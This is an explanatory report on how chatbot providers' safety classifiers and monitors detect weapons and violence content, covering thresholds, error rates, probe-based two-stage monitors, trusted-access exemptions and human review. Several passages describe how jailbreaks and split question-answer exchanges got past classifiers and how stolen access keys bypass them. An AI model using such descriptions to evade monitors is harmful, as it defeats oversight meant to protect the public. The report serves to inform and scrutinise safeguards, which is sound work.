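# Safety classifiers for weapons and violence in chatbots: what is known about their criteria and who can check them

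## What the classifiers are and which parts of them are secret

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores text going into or coming out of a chatbot for content the provider prohibits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run classifiers alongside their chatbots, often as separate, smaller AI models. Among other subjects, these classifiers cover violence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including the material and knowledge that go into making them. A classifier's score can determine whether a user gets an answer, gets one from a weaker model, loses their account or, after staff review, is reported to the police. Providers publish the general policies behind these decisions but much less about how they classify a particular conversation, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the criteria are sensible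 or whether the systems follow them.

### The path of one message

When a user asks a chatbot how a certain toxin affects nerve cells, one safeguard is the model's own training to refuse some requests and to answer others only in general terms. This behaviour works without any classifier. OpenAI ran the main tests of harmful requests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores measure only the trained behaviour.

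Around the model sit the classifiers. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, distinguish input classifiers, which filter what goes into the model, from output classifiers, which check what the model has generated. The input is wider than the typed message. On a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic explains that its checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so a student who uploads lecture notes on toxins can set off a classifier with text that somebody else wrote. If the input passes, the model starts to write, and a classifier can still stop the answer halfway. (Anthropic charges for the part that came out before the block.)

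Scoring everything with a large model would be slow and expensive, so providers check content in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in a domain such as biology, and a slower reasoning model that then reviews that content, sometimes without delaying the answer.

Checking continues after a conversation ends. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes "offline" monitoring, which runs within limits set by data retention and privacy. Because no user is waiting, these monitors can use more computation and perform better, but they cannot block an answer the user has already received. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and to estimate how often the real-time classifiers raise false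 alarms.

People review some of the flagged exchanges. For violence, *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that trained staff read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI says it uses these reviewers because automated systems can pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

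A flag can have several consequences without a human decision. The system can add instructions that steer the answer, a technique Anthropic describes in *Building safeguards for Claude*. It can also block the request or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers than the one the user chose. Anthropic shows a notice in its own apps when a fallback happens. Other consequences affect the user's account and include a warning, suspension or ban. OpenAI also bans other accounts of the same user. The most serious consequence is a referral, a report to law enforcement that the provider makes on its own initiative. OpenAI reserves referrals for conversations that indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

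The stages also affect one another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic loosens restrictions for some vetted organisations by exempting them from certain classifier actions. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different results, and they may not find out which stage was responsible. François and colleagues report that software developers also want more transparency about filters. Participants in their working groups noted that it is often unclear why a filter blocks a specific input or output.

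CBRN cases depend mainly on what information the answer would give. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 accordingly describes training based on the safety of the output rather than the user's intent. In violence cases, the user's intent matters most, and it is harder to see. In the ambiguous conversations that OpenAI built to test Astra, typically no single message revealed it.

### Thresholds, errors and rare events

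A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that score is high enough to act on. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats the threshold as the decision rule that turns a safety signal into a yes-or-no judgement.

Wherever the threshold lies, two errors remain. A false positive is content that the classifier flags although the provider's rules allow it. A false negative is content that the classifier does not flag although the rules prohibit it. Two ratios summarise performance:

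- recall = prohibited content flagged ÷ all prohibited content
- precision = prohibited content flagged ÷ all content flagged

All of these measures take the provider's rules as given. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately routes requests to its Claude Fable 5 model in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because such work is dual-use (the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends). When this happens to a virologist with an innocent project, the classifier has applied the rule correctly. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks out of caution, and it counts these as false positives. Someone who sees only the block, and not the rules, cannot tell whether the classifier made a mistake.

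Reducing either error increases the other because the scores of harmless and dangerous questions overlap. A harmless question about toxins shares most of its vocabulary with a dangerous one, and some harmless questions will score higher than some dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous questions but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so a provider has to choose which error to prefer. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a developer guide from Anthropic, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call the safeguards Fable 5 launched with "deliberately conservative", which means accepting many false positives.

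A better classifier can reduce the overlap, which moving a threshold alone cannot do. When Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic says the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content.

Developers often set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless conversations the classifier may refuse. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, is whatever it achieves at that threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that protect Claude models, the experimenters fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how well different classifiers resisted attack. Systems that work in stages may need two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready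 Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs a probe, which reads the internal activity of Google's model and takes little compute, with a language model that takes much more compute and judges the cases that score between the two thresholds.

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the conversations used to measure it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of benign WildChat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of similarly filtered messages from another public collection, depending on the classifier. A published rate therefore means little without a description of those conversations.

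The rarity of dangerous exchanges has an even larger effect. In an invented example, 100 out of a billion exchanges are dangerous. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of them and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it produces about 500,000 false alarms. Its precision is then 95 ÷ 500,095, or about 0.02%, which means roughly one flag in 5,000 is right.

This may be tolerable for an automatic fallback, since one harmless exchange in 2,000 gets a weaker answer and most users never notice. It is a serious problem for human review. At five minutes a flag, reading all of them takes about 42,000 hours, more than twenty people could do in a year. A reviewer who reads 100 a day would see a dangerous exchange about once in ten weeks and would have to recognise it after thousands of false alarms.

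The provider could raise the threshold. Suppose recall then drops to 80% and the classifier wrongly flags only 0.005% of harmless exchanges. Reviewers would get about 50,000 flags, of which roughly one in 630 would be correct, and the classifier would miss 20 dangerous exchanges instead of 5. Or the provider could run a second, slower classifier on the exchanges the first one flags. If it catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones, about 5,000 false alarms and 90 real cases would remain, so one flag in 57 would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two classifiers make mistakes independently, and two systems built from the same rules probably make some of the same mistakes.

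So a provider has good reason to set a low threshold for a fallback and a higher one for sending an exchange to a human reader. Referral to the police requires a judgement that no score can replace. The example also shows why recall is hard to know. The 5 missed exchanges are among more than 999 million unflagged ones, so random sampling would almost certainly never find them. Estimates of recall have to come largely from test sets written for the purpose, and their accuracy depends on how closely those tests resemble real attempts.

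### Five layers of criteria

"Criteria" is a loose word for what settles a classifier's decision. It covers five things, and providers treat them very differently.

| Layer | What it settles | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Which purposes the provider prohibits | Yes |
| Detailed rules | Where allowed content ends and prohibited content begins, topic by topic | Only in summaries or research versions |
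| Labelled examples | What the classifier actually learns to flag | Rarely |
| Threshold | Which score counts as a flag | Rarely, for a system in service |
| Consequence | What happens after a flag | In part |

The usage policy is the layer that users agree to, and it is too general for them to predict a decision from it. OpenAI's policy prohibits "weapons development" and the use of its services for violence, but a reader can't tell from this whether the chatbot would answer the question about the toxin.

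Anthropic calls its detailed rules a constitution. Its 2025 safeguards report describes how the company sorts uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but related to the threats it worries about. The company withholds the specifics of those threats for fear of encouraging attempts. The most detailed public text comes from a research version of the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) prints the half that lists harmless topics in an appendix. In the paper's experiment, training with examples generated from that list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it helped the classifier distinguish the harmless queries that the researchers used to set its threshold.

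Even published rules would not fully determine a classifier's decisions. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy. It infers a boundary from similarities among thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under the policy. If the labels are inconsistent, or if the examples include no nursing students asking about overdoses, the boundary will differ from the written rule, and reading the rule will not reveal the difference. Newer reasoning classifiers, including OpenAI's, take the written policy as an input each time they judge a text, so the wording affects their decisions more directly. But labelled judgements still shape them. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the decisions of human experts. The company also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform one that reasons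 from the policy.

Research papers include thresholds, as with the 0.1% refusal rate above, but experimental figures don't show which setting a live product uses. A product may also have several thresholds. On its help page *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, Anthropic ties warnings for business customers to "thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account, in addition to the threshold for each message, but doesn't give their values. Even an accurate disclosure would go out of date, because settings change. OpenAI, for example, often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use.

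Companies disclose the consequences of a flag when users would notice them anyway. For example, Anthropic names the model that takes over a flagged biology request and tells users how to switch back. Companies are vaguer about decisions that staff make out of users' sight. OpenAI explains that a flag for violence leads to review and then possibly to a ban or referral. It mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk in serious cases but doesn't publish them. It calls its criteria for going to the police "flexible" because a user may be dangerous without ever naming a target, a means or a time.

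## How CBRN classifiers are set up

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they build classifiers for CBRN content. Anthropic trains its classifiers to recognise the harmful content that its constitution defines. OpenAI first checks whether a text is about biology, then uses a slower model to judge whether it is dangerous. Either company can widen or narrow what it blocks without changing its basic method. Anthropic targeted a narrow class of weapons-related content in May 2025, but when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions.

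### From a constitution to a classifier

Anthropic first writes a constitution, which lists harmful and harmless topics in ordinary language. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the harmful list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals. The harmless list keeps the classifier from refusing too many harmless requests. If all the chemistry in the training data were dangerous, the classifier could learn to treat any chemistry as a warning sign.

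A language model then writes the training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write much of the material. The model writes questions that cover the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes unintended refusals. People write the rules but don't label the examples one by one, so a vague sentence in the constitution can produce many doubtful examples.

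Anthropic next makes the examples more varied. It translates and paraphrases them, puts different developer instructions before them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes preserve the meaning, so the labels stay the same. A language model also writes new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false positives, Anthropic adds harmless text collected from outside contractors rather than from users' conversations. This text may differ from what people really ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions training data closer to real traffic as a possible improvement.

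The company then fine-tunes language models on all this material, which means it continues the training of existing models for the single task of classification. The 2025 system had two such models, one for input and one for output. The output classifier scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and learned to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

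- loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. In a variant that improved performance, p_t is instead the highest estimate so far, because stopping an answer can't be undone. Since the classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, it can stop one that starts like a dangerous answer but would have ended harmlessly.

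Testers then attack the system, and Anthropic retrains it on what they find. When someone discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic can generate similar synthetic ones and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such adjustments often take one to ten days and entirely new defences take weeks to months.

Training against jailbreaks can make CBRN classifiers flag text that has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic trains its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, among other things. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic's help page for developers, warns that encoded data, including the strings that identify versions of a program, can trigger the CBRN filters. Long developer instructions with many conditional rules can also trigger them. A programmer whose request is flagged this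 way would not find the reason in the usage policy.

### A cheap probe and a stronger second check

The 2025 system judged questions and answers separately, and testers found harmful exchanges in which the question and the answer each looked harmless on its own. The 2026 design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It scores the question first, then the answer in batches of tokens while the chatbot is still writing. The researchers' version used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

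Anthropic more than offset that added compute by checking in two stages. The first stage uses less compute per exchange and can tolerate many false positives, because a flag only triggers a second check by a stronger classifier. In an early version, a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second stage. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it processed all traffic.

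The final design replaces the small model with a linear probe. While Claude generates text, it computes a large set of numbers at each token, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

- p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

In this formula, ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This is the only extra computation the probe needs. The researchers calculate the number of operations for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

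Two details of the training keep the probe from flagging too readily. The researchers average its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. A harmful answer often opens with a harmless passage, and equal weights would train the probe to score that passage as partly harmful.

In the version for real traffic, an exchange goes to the second stage when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. There a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

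- final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested this system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

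Combining the probe with a separate classifier also partly addresses the worry that two classifiers built from the same rules will make the same mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This suggests that the probe and the classifier each detect something the other misses.

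However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set both to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. An average over all users can therefore hide a higher rate of false alarms for the people who work closest to the prohibited topics.

A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Each new Claude model needs a new probe, so what gets blocked may change slightly with every release, even if nobody edits the constitution.

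### How Anthropic widened its rules and partly narrowed them again

Anthropic first deployed these classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It designed them narrowly, to block extended, end-to-end help with a CBRN weapon. It did not aim to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, though it accepted that the classifiers might do so incidentally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious."

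Anthropic based its narrow rules on the assumption that attackers without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If that is right, a classifier can miss an occasional answer and still stop these attackers, provided it blocks enough of the others. Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker against threats where a little guidance would be enough.

A year later, Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be considerably more dangerous. It reported that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users capabilities they would not find elsewhere. A narrow rule is hard to write for biology because legitimate work can also involve pathogens and toxins. Producers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on the toxic components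 of snake venom. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers know this and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

The company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Launching early gave programmers and office workers the model sooner, but the block mainly hurt biologists, doctors and patients with questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned about the rerouting.

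Another model could still answer a blocked question. At launch, according to HLTH (2026), sensitive questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and biology and chemistry questions later went to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this fallback works. In Anthropic's own apps, the system reruns the request on Opus and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original message is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Developers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves. Opus has its own classifiers, which can also block the request.

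Checks on text the user did not type, such as files and search results, matter more under the broad rules than under the narrow ones. When the rules prohibit most of virology, a harmless question about an outbreak in the news might trigger a fallback if the web search returns enough technical text.

A false positive can also cost the user money, because Anthropic bills for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It doesn't bill for such blocks in cybersecurity. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and Anthropic says biology is among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The help page gives no figures for those rates. If the request automatically falls back to Opus, Anthropic charges separately for that answer.

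In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the rules. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which benign uses are exempt, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the difference to show mainly in everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and in biology lessons and clinical work.

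Anthropic moved the boundary so that it blocked less of the safety margin. At the same time, the retrained classifier became better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The 85% figure does not separate these two effects or show whose questions still fall back. If 100 biology questions fell back to Opus before the change, about 15 did afterwards. Those 15 could come mostly from virologists, whose questions Anthropic still means to send to Opus, or they could include many from patients, whose questions it doesn't mean to send there.

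Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development. Its help page describes the block slightly more cautiously, with fallbacks for "a large fraction" of dual-use queries rather than all of them. The revision took effect on August 6 in Anthropic's own products and later for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

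Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear content with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. A private company would struggle to write complete rules in this field by itself because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI introduced its biology monitor in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company classed the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map the steps someone might take to turn a known virus into a weapon, and paid most attention to those that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help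 most.

From this work the company derived a taxonomy of content, with three main categories:

- Biological weaponisation is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons processes and that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology is help that makes a meaningful difference to designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
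- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to carry out laboratory work or obtain materials.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests in the first category and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The monitor is meant to catch cases where that training fails. Its first tier, a topic classifier, sends anything related to biology to the second tier, a reasoning model that determines which category of the taxonomy an answer falls into and whether the user may see it. Both tiers cover all the product's traffic, including the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

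OpenAI also disclosed that it set the first threshold by testing the topic classifier on a sample that resembled real traffic and choosing a value at which it caught at least 95% of the biology-related content. About a quarter of what the classifier flagged in that test was not about biology. Such mistakes use some extra computation but rarely harm the user, because the second tier still has to find a problem. To test the reasoning model, OpenAI had biology experts label a set of difficult examples by hand and compared their judgements. The company acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

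*Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts OpenAI's design with Anthropic's, whose first stage looks for jailbreak attempts rather than a topic. Outsiders could assess OpenAI's first tier more easily, since most people would agree on whether a text is about biology. To assess Anthropic's probe, they would first need to know what the constitution counts as harmful. But OpenAI's topic filter leaves nearly all the contested judgements to the reasoning model, and the published descriptions of the three categories leave much open to interpretation. For instance, how much help is "meaningfully uplifting" depends on who receives it.

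The taxonomy also covers only the biological threats within CBRN. The first tier passes only biology-related content to the next tier, although OpenAI rates its models for biological and chemical capability together.

A month later the company applied the same two tiers to GPT-5's reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds rules for developers, who put the model into their own products and whose users OpenAI can't see directly. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users. If OpenAI detects repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use these identifiers and may withdraw access from one who declines. With the identifiers, OpenAI can hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them, or ban that user without cutting off the developer's other users. Some business customers have an agreement that OpenAI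 will not store their conversations. OpenAI still screens their answers for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it detects, but it does not keep the text, so there is less to review afterwards.

Both cards date from the summer of 2025, before GPT-6 Astra. Astra's refusals are adjustable, and how it treats a single question depends more on the account's history.

### Looser rules for vetted users

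Broad classifiers block the scientists who could make the best use of the models, so both companies run or plan trusted-access programmes that loosen restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, which the company was still building when it released GPT-5, is based on its taxonomy. Approved customers get detailed answers on dual-use topics, while weaponisation stays blocked. Before granting access, OpenAI considers the applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use.

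Anthropic began with individual exemptions. From May 2025 it let some organisations use models without the real-time classifiers after manually checking their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Anyone who steals an exempt organisation's access key also gets past the classifiers, so Anthropic paid outside firms to watch for reports of leaked keys and for markets selling them.

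In 2026 the company turned the distinction into separate products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only organisations in a trusted-access programme can use Mythos. The classifiers and other safeguards thus limit public access to capabilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release.

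According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that quotes Anthropic's documents, Mythos 5.1 kept Mythos 5's restrictions on dual-use biology research. A separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The programme was open by invitation only in early September 2026, but researchers could apply by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

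The access scheme came some time after the restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results obtained with Mythos and Opus models. It also said that the company was still blocking life-science research in its most capable model and that an access programme for scientists was a high priority. During that period, Anthropic's staff could do research with the model that most outside biologists could not.

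Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much capability the safeguards remove. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. This gap is an average over many kinds of science, so the loss may be larger in some of them. For the design of new proteins that bind to a target, a common early step in drug development, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

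Vetted users accept closer monitoring in return. Anthropic requires customers who use Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It plans an alternative that would automatically monitor prompts and answers while they stay in the customer's systems.

Anthropic can also tighten restrictions on individual accounts. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4. The effect is like a permanent fallback that applies to every conversation, whatever the subject.

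### What the companies publish about their criteria

The table compares published information on the five layers of criteria. Items marked "Not checked" were not researched for this report, and the company may have published information on them. Anthropic's nuclear classifier was not researched either, and the table leaves it out.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, xAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
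| Usage policy | Public | Public | Not checked |
| Detailed rules | Partly public: harmless topics from a research constitution, and a summary of what Fable 5 blocks | Partly public: definitions of three categories of biological content | Not checked |
| Labelled examples | Not found, though the method of generating them is public | Not found, though the sources of the test labels are public | Not checked |
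| Threshold | Partly public: settings in research papers, but none found for Fable 5 | Partly public: the recall target for the topic classifier, but no setting found for the reasoning model | Not checked |
| Consequence | Partly public: fallback models, notices and billing, but not the full criteria for bans or exemptions | Partly public: blocking, bans and possible referral, but not the full criteria for choosing among them | Not checked |

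## How violence and other policy violations are detected

A chatbot can help a violent user without giving technical information, for example by encouraging a grudge or joining in a fantasy about an attack. To detect violence, a provider therefore has to look for signs of the user's intent as well as for dangerous content in the answers.

Most public information about how OpenAI looks for and acts on these signs comes from *Our commitment to community safety*, which the company published on 28 April 2026. It describes each step but gives no thresholds, error rates, staff numbers or other data that would let a reader check the procedure. According to Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, it appeared while journalists were asking the company about seven lawsuits from families of victims of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which the document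 doesn't mention. OpenAI had good reason to present its procedure favourably.

### From an automated flag to a human reader

OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems" as its detection tools. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited files, while blocklists compare content with known entries. Both find only things somebody has already identified, so neither would recognise a threat that a user has just written.

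OpenAI's examples of such blocklists concern child sexual abuse material rather than violence. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company detects this material with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation and a classifier from Thorn, two organisations that combat it. For conversations about violence, OpenAI probably relies mostly on classifiers and reasoning models. The same document says that OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

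Some classifier decisions take effect immediately. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, says the company automatically blocks answers that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who haven't logged in. The April 2026 document mainly covers what happens when a flag leads to human review. It does not say which tool produces which kind of flag, what score is high enough, or what share of conversations staff read.

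The document says that trained staff assess an account or conversation "when" it is flagged. Taken literally, this means that a person reviews every flag. If so, OpenAI must use a high threshold or several rounds of automated filtering to keep the work manageable, but the document mentions neither.

OpenAI's April document says more about how the company protects users' privacy during review. Reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. In August 2025 the company called them a "small team" trained on its usage policies, in a passage quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. The April document doesn't say how many reviewers there are or how often two reviewers of the same conversation agree. The agreement rate would be especially useful, because a reviewer's judgement of intent is the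 closest thing OpenAI has to a correct answer in most of these cases.

OpenAI has published more about the performance of a classifier for child abuse images, which it announced in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers who previously had to look at 100 images would now look at 52. Each flag is therefore about 1.9 times (100 ÷ 52) as likely to be correct, which fits the article's statement that flagged images are "twice as likely" to show abuse.

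These figures don't reveal the classifier's threshold or the features it responds to. OpenAI could publish a similar comparison for violence, though it would be less informative, because people can usually agree on whether an image shows abuse but disagree more often about whether an angry user is serious.

### What the moderation endpoint measures

OpenAI also offers developers a moderation endpoint, a service to which their software can send text or images and get back a score for each of several categories of harmful content. In the version that OpenAI released in September 2024, five categories involve violence:

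- "violence" covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury.
- "violence/graphic" covers the same subjects in graphic detail.
- "harassment/threatening" covers harassment that includes violence or serious harm towards its target.
- "hate/threatening" covers hateful content that includes violence or serious harm towards a group.
- "illicit/violent" covers advice on wrongdoing that involves violence or getting hold of a weapon.

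The first two categories depend on what a text depicts. A war report or a chapter of a crime novel can score high on both. A calm question about when a school's doors are unlocked would probably score close to zero, though an attacker might ask it as well as a parent. The endpoint's scores are therefore weak evidence of a user's plans.

Outsiders who test messages on the endpoint also can't assume that ChatGPT would flag the same ones. Developers can apply the endpoint to their own products and set their own thresholds and consequences. The April document does not say that ChatGPT's monitoring uses the same categories, and the staff who review ChatGPT conversations also consider the user's behaviour over time.

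### Why a single message is rarely enough

OpenAI says that a message may seem harmless by itself but be part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several, that suggests something more worrying. It takes a similar approach to scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns. In an October 2025 report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". An influence campaign consists of many posts that would each be acceptable from an ordinary user.

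An invented example shows how much a pattern can add. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of three signs is 20 times as common among such users as among everyone else. The signs might be admiration for a past attacker, questions about getting a weapon and anger at a particular group of people. For a user who shows one sign, the odds are

- 1/1,000,000 × 20 = 1/50,000

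and for a user who shows all three, if the signs are independent of each other,

- 1/1,000,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 1/125

Staff could realistically read the conversations of 125 people, but not 50,000, to find one who is planning an attack. Even after three strong signs, nearly all of those 125 people would be harmless.

The signs are also not independent. Someone writing a novel about a school shooting is likely to show all three, so the real odds would be worse than 1 in 125. This is one reason fiction is hard to judge. A reviewer can look for details that connect a story to real life, but even these may not be conclusive. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI employees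 debated whether to report him, and the company's leaders decided against it. As far as the employees knew, he had not committed any violence since.

History and news cause a different problem, because the violent content usually comes from someone other than the user. A student who asks why an attacker chose a certain day may use the same words as an admirer of that attacker. A reporter may paste in a threat and ask whether it resembles earlier ones. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but to leave out details that would help someone carry out an attack. This training covers what the answer should contain, but not whether the question should count as a warning sign in the user's record.

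To find patterns, a provider also has to keep conversations and connect them to one person. If a user isn't logged in or opens a second account, the provider may be able to connect only some of their conversations. OpenAI doesn't say how far back its systems check, or whether older warning signs count for less than recent ones. A short period would miss someone who prepares slowly, while a long one could keep a user under suspicion for something they wrote in a bad week a year earlier.

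### Deeper investigation, bans and referrals

When reviewers see signs of potentially serious real-world harm, they refer the case for a more thorough investigation. OpenAI says that this happens in a "limited subset of cases" and that investigators assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", which it hasn't published. It also doesn't disclose the risk levels or the number of cases. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

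According to Mint's article, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to work out the criteria for referring users to the authorities by going through about ten cases. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI told the newspaper that excessive enforcement could also do harm, for instance when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. The disagreement was partly about values, since two people can agree that a user has a 1% chance of committing violence and still disagree about whether to call the police.

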